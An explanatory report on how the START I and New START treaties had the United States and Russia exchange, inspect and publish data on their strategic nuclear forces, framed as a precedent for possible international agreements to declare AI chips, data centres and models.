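# What START and New START disclosed to the other side and to the public, and whether AI agreements could do the same

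## What are START and New START, and who learns what under them?

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. START I was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and New START from February 2011 to 5 February 2026. Under both treaties, the two countries gave each other detailed lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, and let each other's inspectors visit to check them. Under START I, the public could obtain most of the site-by-site data. Under New START, the joint public release contained only three totals for each side.

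Governments that compete in AI may one day agree to limit it, or to keep each other informed about it. Either kind of agreement would need each side to state its AI holdings, meaning the AI chips, data centres, models and training activity that the state or its companies control. Some of these are in classified programmes and others are trade secrets, which raises the question of whether rivals could disclose them to each other without publishing them. The United States and Russia did something like this with their nuclear forces under START and New START, for most of the years between 1994 and 2023.

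### Delivery vehicles, launchers and warheads

A strategic delivery vehicle is a weapon that can carry a nuclear warhead from one of these countries to the other. It may be a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) or a heavy bomber. A missile sits in a launcher, which is an underground silo, a large truck or a tube in a submarine's hull. Each warhead on a missile has its own re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped container that protects it from heat as it re-enters the atmosphere. One missile can carry several warheads, so negotiators have had to count both missiles and warheads.

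### Why rivals list their forces for each other

With or without a treaty, each government would watch the other's arsenal using satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, which arms control agreements call national technical means. But this intelligence leaves gaps. Before START I, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built and worried that some were hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (December 2011).

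A list narrows the gap because it ties weapons to places. New START's shared database recorded every missile's location and serial number. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that a missile found at an unlisted site, or at a listed site other than its recorded one, would have been a violation in itself. Nobody had to prove what its owner meant to do with it. A state that wanted extra missiles would have had to hide them in separate facilities, which might have cost too much to be worthwhile.

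The other motive is planning, because military staffs that know little about an opponent prepare for the worst case, and the opponent then reacts to their preparations. The exchange therefore drew support from beyond the usual advocates of arms control. Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican who later questioned the timing of the vote on New START, warned in November 2009 that each country would lose information about the other's forces once START I expired.

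### Why a list needs checking

A list has to be checked, and analysts can check part of it from satellite images. Silos are easy to check this way. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) gives the size of an American Minuteman silo as about 80 feet deep and 25 feet across, so digging one leaves some 40,000 cubic feet of earth on the site. Over two months in 2021, several teams outside government reported hundreds of new silos in northern China from satellite imagery.

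It is much harder to tell what a silo contains. When the door is shut, an analyst cannot see whether there is a missile inside, let alone how many warheads it carries. Even in one commercial image of a submarine with its missile tubes open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five round shapes were loaded missile canisters or seals against seawater. American government satellites produce images about three times sharper than most high-resolution commercial ones, but even these cannot show the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

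New START relied on inspectors to check how many warheads missiles carried. Each side could make up to ten short-notice visits a year to the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases, and up to eight more to places such as storage sites and test ranges. At a missile base, the hosts first told the team how many warheads each missile there carried. The team then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

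The order of these steps was largely what made the inspections effective, since the hosts had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before they knew which one the team would choose. Ten visits a year is still a small sample. Suppose that one missile in twenty carried undeclared warheads, that all ten visits went to missiles, and that the picks were random across the force. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, in one year and over 90 percent in five. A state could hardly count on hiding a violation of this size for long, though it might hide one briefly.

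Morić and Korda think that satellites could do much of the inspectors' work if each side opened silo doors and submarine hatches at agreed times. They accept that this would at first be less likely to catch violations, but point out that inspections rarely uncover direct breaches and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is usually a better warning. Their scheme would still need the two governments to resume exchanging data, because the satellite images could only be used to check numbers that each side had declared.

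### From START I to the expiry of New START

American and Soviet negotiators arrived at this combination gradually. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the parties relied on national technical means and eventually added data exchanges and on-site inspections. The SALT II treaty of 1979 included a simple list of weapon numbers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added detailed data and on-site inspections, and START I applied the same methods to strategic weapons.

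| Treaty | Signed | In force | Main limits for each side | How warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for every weapon of a type |
| Moscow Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 2003 to 5 February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Each side used its own definition |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 700 deployed delivery vehicles; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers | The actual number on each deployed missile; one for each deployed bomber |

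The Soviet Union broke up a few months after signing START I, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All four took on the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, which entered into force only in 1994. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the treaty's ceiling as 6,000 "accountable" warheads. Warheads were counted under an attribution rule, so an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, for example, counted as ten warheads although it could carry twenty.

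The Moscow Treaty set a limit without agreed definitions or checks. The United States counted bomber weapons stored near their aircraft, while Russia did not count bomber weapons at all. Each side declared its own total, and the other could not confirm it. The George W. Bush administration considered this sufficient. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told senators that neither side had an interest in evading the terms. START I's inspections were also still running. Those inspections ended when START I expired in December 2009, and for the next fourteen months the Moscow Treaty was the only one of the three treaties in force.

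Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague. The US Senate consented to ratification by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, the Russian parliament approved the treaty the next month, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Both countries met its limits by the seven-year deadline. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed.

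Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, while promising to stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Russian state news agency TASS reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that no official answer followed. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* likewise records no American response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

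### New START's three limits

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, as New START's formal title begins, set these ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles, with each deployed heavy bomber counting as one more
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

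A missile is deployed when it sits in its launcher. If a crew takes it out for maintenance, both the missile and the empty launcher become non-deployed. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives the example of a Trident submarine going in for a long overhaul.

Under American plans, each of these submarines would have 20 working tubes. Once the crew unloads a full submarine, its 20 missiles no longer count towards the limit of 700, and their warheads no longer count towards the limit of 1,550. The 20 empty tubes still count towards the limit of 800. The United States planned to have 14 such submarines, with two in overhaul at any time, which gives 280 tubes but only 240 deployed missiles.

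New START's limit of 800 launchers included empty ones because the treaty did not limit missiles in storage. Without that cap, either side could have kept hundreds of empty launchers and quickly loaded them with stored missiles after leaving the treaty, which arms controllers call breakout.

The 1,550 limit also left out some strategic warheads. The treaty did not count those in storage, and it counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators settled on one per bomber as an arbitrary figure.

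Such figures can be aggregate numbers, which are national totals for each category that the treaty limits, or disaggregated data, which break those totals down by weapon type, base or both. For example, in 2010 the Obama administration outlined a force of up to 720 deployed delivery vehicles, 20 more than the treaty would allow. That aggregate number broke down into up to 420 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and up to 60 bombers. A more detailed breakdown would also give the number at each base.

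### Who learns what

Tracing who learned the number of warheads on a single missile in its silo shows how far knowledge spread under New START.

Inspectors got the closest look at the weapons. When they arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. They could also read the serial numbers on the missiles the treaty allowed them to inspect, but they had no right to see a warhead's design.

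The other government had the database, which gave the total number of warheads on all the missiles at a given base, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its officials learned how many warheads an individual missile carried only through their inspectors. But the database covered the whole country, and they also received a notification whenever a missile moved between declared sites or was loaded into or removed from a launcher. The two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months.

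US senators' main task came before the data exchange began, so they had to judge whether New START's rules would yield enough information before the treaty had produced any. The Senate's Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees held hearings and briefings on the treaty in 2010, and the full Senate voted on it that December. The treaty entered into force the following February, and the first databases were due within 45 days.

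The public could not trace the missile from New START's joint release, which gave three national totals for each side, one for each limit, unless the two governments agreed to release more. Each government could also publish data on its own forces. "Details in private, totals in public" fairly describes that joint release but not START I, under which an outsider could also obtain most of the figures for individual bases.

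## How did START I exchange data, and how did site-by-site figures become public?

Outsiders could obtain figures for individual bases under START I because the two governments had agreed which exchanged data they could publish, and when. Most of the data was in a part of the treaty called the Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), which listed the weapons and facilities the treaty covered. Each side updated its own entries every six months.

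### What the MOU contained

According to the US government's official commentary, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the MOU has a preamble, four sections and ten annexes. The sections mostly gave national figures. Section I set the number of warheads that each type of missile or bomber would count as carrying, and Section II gave the totals for weapons under the treaty's main limits. Section III covered missiles that a side had chosen to count with fewer warheads than before. Section IV gave totals for items under other limits, such as test launchers. The Soviet Union listed 37 fixed test launchers there and had to destroy 12 before the treaty entered into force to meet its limit of 25.

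The annexes held the detail:

| Annex | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | ICBMs and their launchers, by base and location |
| B | SLBMs and their launchers, by base and location |
| C | Heavy bombers, by base and location |
| D | ICBMs and SLBMs at space launch sites |
| E | Facilities that a side had closed under the treaty's procedures |
| F | Technical data on missiles and mobile launchers |
| G | Technical data on heavy bombers |
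| H | Technical data on long-range nuclear cruise missiles carried by bombers |
| I | Other lists, such as weapon names and inspectors' points of entry |
| J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

The site-by-site figures came from Annexes A, B and C, which did not always show where a weapon was. The annexes listed a submarine in overhaul under its home base, because listing it at a shipyard would have brought the shipyard under the treaty, and neither side could have protected the sensitive equipment there during an inspection. They listed American submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland under a facility in Charleston, South Carolina. The negotiators could accept this for submarines in overhaul because each side could generally track submarines with satellites and other national technical means.

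The technical annexes helped inspectors recognise what they were looking at. Each side also displayed its weapons so that the other could measure them and check the measurements against the declared dimensions.

### How the two sides kept the data current

The two sides exchanged their first set of data before they signed the treaty in July 1991. They chose 1 September 1990 as the common date for the figures, which gave each side time to study the other's. Listing a number in the MOU did not mean that the other side accepted it, so either government could question it later. The exceptions were numbers that the text said were accepted, such as the warhead numbers of existing missile types.

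Under the *Protocol on Notifications* (Federation of American Scientists), each side had to send a full update within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and another within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. Between updates, it had to report most changes in the listed data within five days, giving the number and type of weapons, their location and the date of the change.

Some events had their own reporting deadlines. A government had five days to report that it had begun digging a new missile silo, and 48 hours to report that it had finished moving a non-deployed missile between facilities. By 1 February each year, each side also had to state how many deployed weapons of each type it planned to have at the end of that year. The two countries sent these messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were in continuous contact, and the receiving side had to acknowledge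 each message within an hour.

Inspectors could make up to 15 visits a year to check the updated data. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, they could also check the first exchange of data and any newly declared facility, and inspect suspect sites for covert assembly of mobile missiles. The MOU also listed facilities that inspectors had no right to enter.

### What each side could publish

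Article VIII of START I allowed each government to publish all of both sides' MOU data for 1 September 1990, along with the attached photographs. It barred them from publishing geographic coordinates and site diagrams unless both sides agreed. It required only that the two governments consult each other about releasing later data.

The Soviet Union wanted the ban on coordinates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that the coordinates of American facilities were normally unclassified, but that the Soviet Union wanted to keep those of its own sensitive facilities from the public. The two governments therefore put the coordinates in a separate agreement, along with the site diagrams, which had coordinates marked on them. The official analysis of Annex J, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes this agreement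 as classified and says the Soviet Union demanded it. The US Senate received the agreement's text and annexes.

Soviet negotiators also limited how much the American government itself would learn. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had given some coordinates to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, or about 30 metres. START I generally gave them only to the nearest minute, or roughly one nautical mile, because the Soviet side worried that greater precision might have military value. If two similar sites were too close together for the other side to tell apart, it could ask for more information, and the owner had 15 days to reply.

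The question of later data remained open until 4 May 1994, seven months before the treaty entered into force. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's body for settling questions of implementation, then adopted a set of release rules, which became Annex 1 to the Notification Protocol. The starting point was that neither side could publish what the notifications contained. The annex then made exceptions for particular kinds of notification. The version in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) covers 153 kinds:

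- 100 that either side could publish after three months
- 29 that either side could publish after three months unless the sender objected
- 24 that neither side could publish

The 100 included the six-monthly MOU updates and reports of new facilities and new silos. The sender could block publication of many notifications about operations, such as the movement of mobile missiles away from their bases and major exercises involving bombers. Notices of missile flight tests and the identifying numbers of individual mobile missiles stayed confidential. For any notification, neither government could publish the coordinates of a facility, the names and passport numbers of inspectors, or the other side's original text.

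The three months began when the activity described in a notification ended. For an MOU update, the State Department seems to have counted from the date of the data, since U.S. State Department (2009) lists the 1 January 2009 totals as released on 1 April.

Under these rules, only the separate agreement on coordinates and site diagrams was classified. The rest of an MOU update was confidential for three months, after which either government could publish it. The treaty texts therefore support the State Department's description of what it offered the public as the "complete unclassified MOU data". Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst, gave a different description in the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange*, writing that the data exchanged under START I "was classified" and that the two sides released aggregate numbers from it twice a year.

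### How the figures reached readers

Twice a year, the U.S. State Department published a fact sheet with the main totals. Its *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) lists 814 delivery vehicles and 3,909 warheads for Russia on 1 January 2009, and 1,198 delivery vehicles and 5,576 warheads for the United States. It also gives the number of warheads on missiles alone and the total throw-weight, the weight that the missiles could carry towards their targets. Further tables break these totals down by weapon type. They show that Russia had 104 SS-18 missiles, but not where they were.

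To find the locations, a reader needed the MOU itself. According to a footnote to the fact sheet, anyone could request it from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, but this could be inconvenient. After Pavel Podvig (2006), a researcher who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, published his reading of the July 2006 data, an American reader who had searched the State Department's website without success asked where to find the corresponding U.S. figures. Podvig suggested contacting the bureau.

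Three years later, Podvig was still telling readers to write to the department for the documents, but this time another reader replied with a link to them on the department's website. The Federation of American Scientists also posted a copy of Russia's July 2009 MOU, so anyone could read it without having to request it.

### Why START warheads were not real warheads

The published warhead totals came from the attribution rule, which counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads fixed for its type in Section I of the MOU. For a new type, that was generally the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on it. Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than its attributed number, but one that carried fewer still counted as carrying the full number.

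The counting rule for bombers was cruder. A Russian bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as eight warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry 16. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, no matter how many bombs it could carry.

The State Department's figures for Russia in January 2009 show how the rule worked:

| Weapon | Number deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Total warheads |
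|---|---|---|---|
| SS-25 ICBM | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| SS-27 ICBM | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| SS-19 ICBM | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| SS-18 ICBM | 104 | 10 | 1,040 |
| SS-N-18 SLBM | 96 | 3 | 288 |
| SS-N-20 SLBM | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| SS-N-23 SLBM | 96 | 4 | 384 |
| RSM-56 SLBM | 36 | 6 | 216 |
| Heavy bombers | 77 | 8 | 616 |
| **Total** | **814** | | **3,909** |

Anyone who knew how many weapons of each type Russia had deployed could work out the warhead total without knowing what any missile carried. The governments could therefore publish these totals without disclosing how many warheads they had actually loaded.

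Colonel Sergei Ryzhkov of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center gave the first totals for July 2009, telling a Russian newspaper that the country had 811 delivery vehicles and 3,906 warheads under START rules. In August, Podvig concluded on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009) that the only change since January was the withdrawal of three SS-25 missiles. Each missile counted as one warhead, so both totals fell by three.

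Podvig estimated the actual numbers at 631 delivery vehicles and 2,822 warheads. The START totals were higher by 180 delivery vehicles and 1,084 warheads, so by his estimate more than a quarter of the warheads in the official total were not deployed. His figures included submarines in overhaul, so he thought the number of warheads ready for use was lower still.

Much of the difference came from empty launchers. START I counted every deployed launcher as if it held a missile, generally until its owner had destroyed or converted it under the treaty's procedures. A new submarine's tubes counted as full from the day it was launched. Russia's 40 launchers for SS-N-20 missiles still added 400 warheads to its total in 2009. A reader commenting on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Some New START data released* (2011) described two submarines of the class that carried these missiles, with 40 launchers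 between them, as idle. If Podvig left out these launchers, they would explain over a third of the gap in warheads.

Other countries' totals also included warheads that were no longer there. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 866 warheads for Ukraine in July 1998, although all the nuclear warheads there had already gone to Russia. The treaty attributed these warheads to missiles and bombers that Ukraine had not yet destroyed, so they remained in the count.

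In January 2009 the United States declared 50 empty silos, built for the retired Peacekeeper missile, as Minuteman III silos. In July it listed them as Peacekeeper silos again. This second change raised its declared warhead total without adding any weapons, because the Peacekeeper counted as ten warheads and the Minuteman III as three at most. When a reader of Podvig's website asked about the increase, Podvig explained the change of label but did not know the reason for it.

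### What analysts could do with the figures for each base

When the full July 2009 MOU came out at the beginning of October, Podvig corrected his August estimate, lowering it to 608 delivery vehicles and 2,683 warheads (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2009). The August estimate was in effect his January figures minus the three SS-25s. The full MOU showed that Russia had also withdrawn nine SS-18s, with ten warheads each, and two SS-19s, with six each. These 11 missiles accounted for 102 of the 142 warheads by which his estimate had fallen since January.

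Ryzhkov's totals had not shown this. The START count fell by only three delivery vehicles. It would have fallen by at least 11 if Russia had also destroyed the 11 silos, so the silos must still have been in the count. The MOU helped to expose such cases because it listed launchers and missiles separately. According to one reader of the MOU, for example, Russia had 176 deployed SS-25 launchers but only 174 deployed missiles for them.

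The same entries suggest that Ryzhkov's totals were slightly too high. The State Department had counted 180 deployed SS-25 launchers in January, four more than the reader found in July. Podvig also noticed that Russia had moved one Tu-160 bomber into the test category, which removed another eight warheads from the count. If nothing else had changed, the START totals for July would have been 809 delivery vehicles and 3,897 warheads.

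The MOU sometimes made it possible to follow a single missile. Russia declared 49 silo-based SS-27s in July 2009, one fewer than in January. Podvig guessed that the missing missile had been out of its silo on the reporting date and expected the number to return to 50. A reader then found an undeployed SS-27 listed at the factory in Votkinsk and identified it as one that had come back from the base at Tatishchevo, where the other 49 were. The site-by-site data suggested where the missile was, which the national total alone could not have done.

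The reader also used the MOU to look for signs of future deployments. In July 2009, one of the four operating sites at the Teykovo missile base had three SS-25s, two had 15 mobile SS-27s between them, and the fourth was empty because Russia had removed its nine SS-25 launchers. He thought the empty site might receive the first RS-24s, a new mobile missile with several warheads, that December. He also calculated from the entries for new missiles that the Votkinsk factory had built four SS-27s in the first half of the year. This figure was useful for judging how fast Russia could replace its older weapons, which the treaty's totals did not show.

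Podvig had been doing similar work for years. In July 2006, he estimated that Russia had 760 delivery vehicles able to carry up to 3,360 warheads. He attributed most of the change since January to the retirement of SS-25s, which was continuing at Yur'ya and had just begun at Kansk and Irkutsk. An analyst with only the national SS-25 total could have seen the decline, but not which missile divisions were losing missiles.

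Because Podvig published his figures base by base, others could also catch his mistakes. One reader noticed that he had listed 40 SS-18s at Dombarovsky in January 2006 and 46 in July, and asked what had changed. The number of missiles there hadn't changed, but Podvig had misread an interview with a Russian commander and concluded that some were gone.

Even with the MOU, he could not tell in 2009 whether certain Russian weapons were operational or how many warheads they carried. His rough figure of 2,528 operationally deployed warheads assumed that every bomber of one type had a full set of 16 cruise missiles, which he thought unlikely.

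The July 2009 MOU was the last before START I expired that December. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen complained that no one could tell from the first joint New START figures, published in 2011, which Russian missiles were gone.

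## What did New START make the two sides tell each other?

Under New START, the two sides still gave each other figures for every base, so the American government could tell which Russian missiles were gone. These figures now included the number of warheads the missiles at each base actually carried, which the figures under START I's attribution rule had not.

The rules for the exchange were in a ten-part Protocol to the treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense publishes the text. Parts Two and Four set out the data each side had to provide and the notifications it had to send, respectively, and Part Five gave inspectors the right to check.

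### What the database contained

Part Two has nine sections, in roughly the same order as the data in START I. The U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the department wrote for the Senate in 2010, goes through them in turn:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| I | General rules, such as the requirement for an identifying number on every missile and bomber |
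| II | National totals for the treaty's three limits |
| III | ICBMs, their launchers and their warheads, by base and location |
| IV | SLBMs, their launchers and their warheads, by base and location |
| V | Heavy bombers and the warheads counted for them, by base and location |
| VI | Missiles and launchers at space launch sites |
| VII | Technical data on missiles and mobile launchers |
| VIII | Features that distinguish one version of a bomber from another |
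| IX | Other lists, such as inspectors' points of entry and closed facilities |

If a side had none of an item, it entered a row of dashes. A row of asterisks meant the item existed and the data would follow when available. As under START I, receiving the first set of figures did not mean agreeing with them.

Section III covered ICBM bases. A base for silo missiles consisted of one or more groups of silos and a maintenance facility. Each side had to state how many missiles were inside and outside launchers, how many launchers were loaded and empty, and how many warheads the deployed missiles carried. Each side also gave the position of each silo to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude.

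Section IV asked for similar figures for submarines. As in START I's Memorandum of Understanding, a submarine in overhaul appeared under its home base.

Bombers move around more, so Section V recorded both where each one was based and where it was located. A bomber visiting another air base could appear in two places in the database, so the two sides counted only the "based" entries toward their totals to avoid counting it twice.

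Section VI mattered less for the United States because its space launch sites had only above-ground launch pads, which the treaty did not count as launchers under the limit of 800.

Sections VII and VIII helped inspectors identify what they saw. Inspectors could also use the missile dimensions in Section VII to work out which containers and buildings were large enough to hold a missile and were therefore open to inspection. Much of this data came from START I, but some weapons had never been exhibited under that treaty, so Russia had to exhibit its RS-24 mobile missile and the United States its B-2A bomber before inspections could begin.

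Section IX listed the facilities that inspectors could visit and those they could not. It also listed facilities that a side had closed, which inspectors could still visit in case that side started using them again.

### How base figures became national totals

The national totals in Section II were the sums of the entries in Sections III to VI. The following table shows the calculation for an invented country with three bases. Its submarine base has 60 missile tubes, but 20 are empty because one submarine is in overhaul.

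| Base | Deployed missiles or bombers | Warheads | Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM base | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Submarine base | 40 | 160 | 60 |
| Air base | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **National total** | **110** | **250** | **130** |

The three totals correspond to the treaty's limits of 700, 1,550 and 800. Every deployed missile was in exactly one deployed launcher, so subtracting the first total from the third gives the number of non-deployed launchers and bombers. The invented country has 20, all of them empty submarine tubes. The U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) lists 494 deployed delivery vehicles and 881 launchers and bombers in total for Russia on 1 March 2012, so 387 were non-deployed. Russia was over the limit of 800, but neither side had to meet the limits until 2018.

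The warhead column combines two counting rules. For missiles, the two sides counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on each one. Each re-entry vehicle counted as one warhead, even if it carried a conventional weapon. Decoys and ballast did not count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that these objects were not nuclear.

Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, because bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State defended the low figure by saying that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike and therefore make a crisis less dangerous. This was still an attribution rule like those in START I, so the invented air base would count as 20 warheads whether its storage bunkers held 300 bombs or none.

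For this reason, the treaty defined a "warhead" as a unit for counting and used other terms for the physical objects. The table's total of 250 is made up of 230 counted re-entry vehicles and an agreed figure of 20 for the bombers.

### Warheads on a base and warheads on a missile

The database gave the number of warheads at each base, and only inspectors learned the number on each missile, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Department of State's description is slightly less clear about missile bases. It includes warheads in the data for Sections III and IV, but the phrase "by base and location" could refer only to the facilities. For bombers, it explains how to calculate the number of warheads at each air base.

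A total for the base does not show how many warheads each missile carries, since missiles of the same type can carry different numbers. The invented ICBM base, with 50 missiles and 70 warheads, might have 40 missiles with one warhead and ten with three, or 30 with one and 20 with two. The database entry would be the same in both cases.

### When each side had to report

The two sides began exchanging information before the treaty entered into force. They had agreed to apply some of its provisions from the day they signed it, 8 April 2010. One of these required diagrams of every site that inspectors might visit, which were due before either country's legislature had approved the treaty.

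| What was due | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Site diagrams | 45 days after signature | 23 May 2010 |
| Names of inspectors | 25 days after entry into force | 2 March 2011 |
| First full set of data | 45 days after entry into force | 22 March 2011 |
| Full update | 30 days after each six-month period | End of March and September each year |
| Most changes in the data | Five days after the event | Throughout the year |

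The first data described each side's forces on 5 February 2011, the day the treaty entered into force, according to the U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). The six-month periods ran from 1 March, the start of the following month, so each later update described forces at the beginning of March or September.

Between updates, each side had five days to report any event that changed the database. The notification had to give the number and type of weapons, their location with coordinates, the date of the change and, where applicable, each weapon's identifying number, so that the other side could correct its own copy. A missile travelling between two facilities had to arrive within 30 days, and its owner had to report the change in the numbers at both places.

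Warheads were the exception to the five-day rule, because each side had to report their numbers only in the six-monthly updates. If a crew took two warheads off a missile in April and put them back in August, neither the March nor the September figures would show it.

Each side had to give advance notice of some events so that the other could watch them by satellite. For example, it had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, and at least 30 days' notice before it began to destroy a weapon or convert it to another use. It then had to report the start and finish of the destruction or conversion within five days. Each January, it had to say how many weapons of each type it planned to destroy or convert that year.

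The treaty also provided for an exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Each side would share recordings from the same number of launches each year, up to five. The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), the joint body that settled questions about how to carry out the treaty, would discuss how many launches to cover and which ones.

### How the messages travelled and what the serial numbers added

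The two countries sent most notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had also carried START I's messages. All notifications gave times in Greenwich Mean Time, so that staff in Washington and Moscow would not disagree about when a deadline fell. A few, such as notice that a base was temporarily exempt from inspection, went through diplomatic channels instead. Inspectors already in the host country handed their notices to their escorts.

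An officer in one of these centres who read that a missile had left a silo, and later that a missile had arrived at a repair plant, needed to know whether it was the same one. New START solved this by requiring each side to mark every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber with a unique identifier, a combination of letters and numbers that it could not use twice. Under START I, notices of changes had given such identifiers only for missiles used with mobile launchers, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*.

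Identifiers let analysts compare separate reports about the same missile and follow it from the factory to a base, then to a repair plant and back. Inspectors at any of these places might check its number. A government could still put a false number on a secret missile, but it would have to explain if inspectors found a number that did not match the database, or the same number in two places.

### How inspectors tested the data

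START I used separate inspections to check warhead numbers and updated data. New START combined much of this work in Type One inspections, the ten visits a year to missile, submarine and bomber bases. A side could inspect no more than two bases twice in a year. Type Two inspections were the eight visits a year to places such as storage sites and repair plants.

Before a Type One inspection, the inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten people was coming. The team did not have to name the base it wanted to inspect until four hours after it arrived in the country, and the hosts had 24 hours to take it there.

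The inspectors' journey to the base gave the hosts time to hide something, so the treaty required the hosts to stop certain activities there within an hour of the deadline for naming the base. They could not move missiles or objects large enough to contain them, open silo doors, or work on the warheads. The inspectors would not yet be there to check compliance, although satellites might detect some kinds of movement.

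An inspection would also be less useful if most of a base's weapons were away, so the escorts had to tell the inspectors how many were there. If the team found fewer than 50 percent of the base's deployed ICBMs, 30 percent of its deployed SLBMs or 70 percent of its deployed bombers, it could inspect another base or go home without using one of its ten visits. The threshold was lowest for SLBMs because some submarines would be at sea.

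At an ICBM base, the hosts had an hour to brief the inspection team and hand over written figures, including the total number of warheads, the number on each deployed missile, and the numbers of empty silos and non-deployed missiles. They also provided a diagram showing where everything was. The team leader received all of this before choosing one missile for a warhead count and, if the base had any empty silos, one of those to check.

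The inspectors could look at the covers before the hosts put them over the re-entry vehicles. The treaty set no time limit on the warhead count, but inspectors had to finish checking non-deployed missiles and launchers within 24 hours. If the supposedly empty silo contained a missile, they could count its warheads too.

At an air base, the team could choose up to three bombers and count the nuclear weapons on board. The hosts would normally have said in the briefing that there were none, and the team could confirm this. Each bomber still counted as one warhead in the national total.

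Type Two inspections mainly checked weapons that were not deployed. At a storage site, for example, inspectors could read the identifiers on non-deployed missiles and look for missiles that were not on the list. They could also confirm that a side had destroyed the weapons it reported destroyed. A government destroying solid-fuelled missiles had to collect the remains in two batches a year, each containing about a quarter of the year's total, so inspectors could see the remains of at least half the missiles.

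Both kinds of inspection were limited to facilities that a side had declared, including those it had since closed. Inspectors could not visit an undeclared building, even if they suspected it contained missiles. To find secret sites, each side would have relied on satellites and other national technical means, which the other side had promised not to jam or otherwise obstruct.

After a visit, the team leader and an escort signed a report in English and Russian. The inspectors could not take photographs themselves, but if they had an unanswered question about an object or building, they could ask the hosts to photograph it and attach the picture to the report. Either government could take a dispute to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC).

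### What happened when one missile left its silo

The invented ICBM base shows how these rules worked together. Suppose its 50 missiles are all of one type, which can carry up to three warheads. Forty carry one warhead each and ten carry three each, for a total of 70 warheads. On 10 May, a crew takes one of the three-warhead missiles out of its silo and moves it to the base's maintenance facility.

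The missile and the silo both become non-deployed that day. The country's total of deployed delivery vehicles falls from 110 to 109, and its warhead total falls from 250 to 247. The total for launchers and bombers stays at 130, because the empty silo still counts.

The owner has until 15 May to report the change. The notification gives the date, the place and the missile's identifier. Officials on the other side can then correct the base's entry to 49 deployed missiles, one non-deployed missile and one empty silo. But they have no new warhead figure, so the database still lists 70 warheads at the base, and they cannot tell from it alone whether the missile carried one, two or three warheads.

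The next full update is due by the end of September, more than four months after the crew removed the missile. If the missile is still out of its silo at the beginning of that month, the update will show 67 warheads. If the crew puts it back in August, the update will show 70 if the missile carries all three warheads, as the March update did, or 68 if it carries only one.

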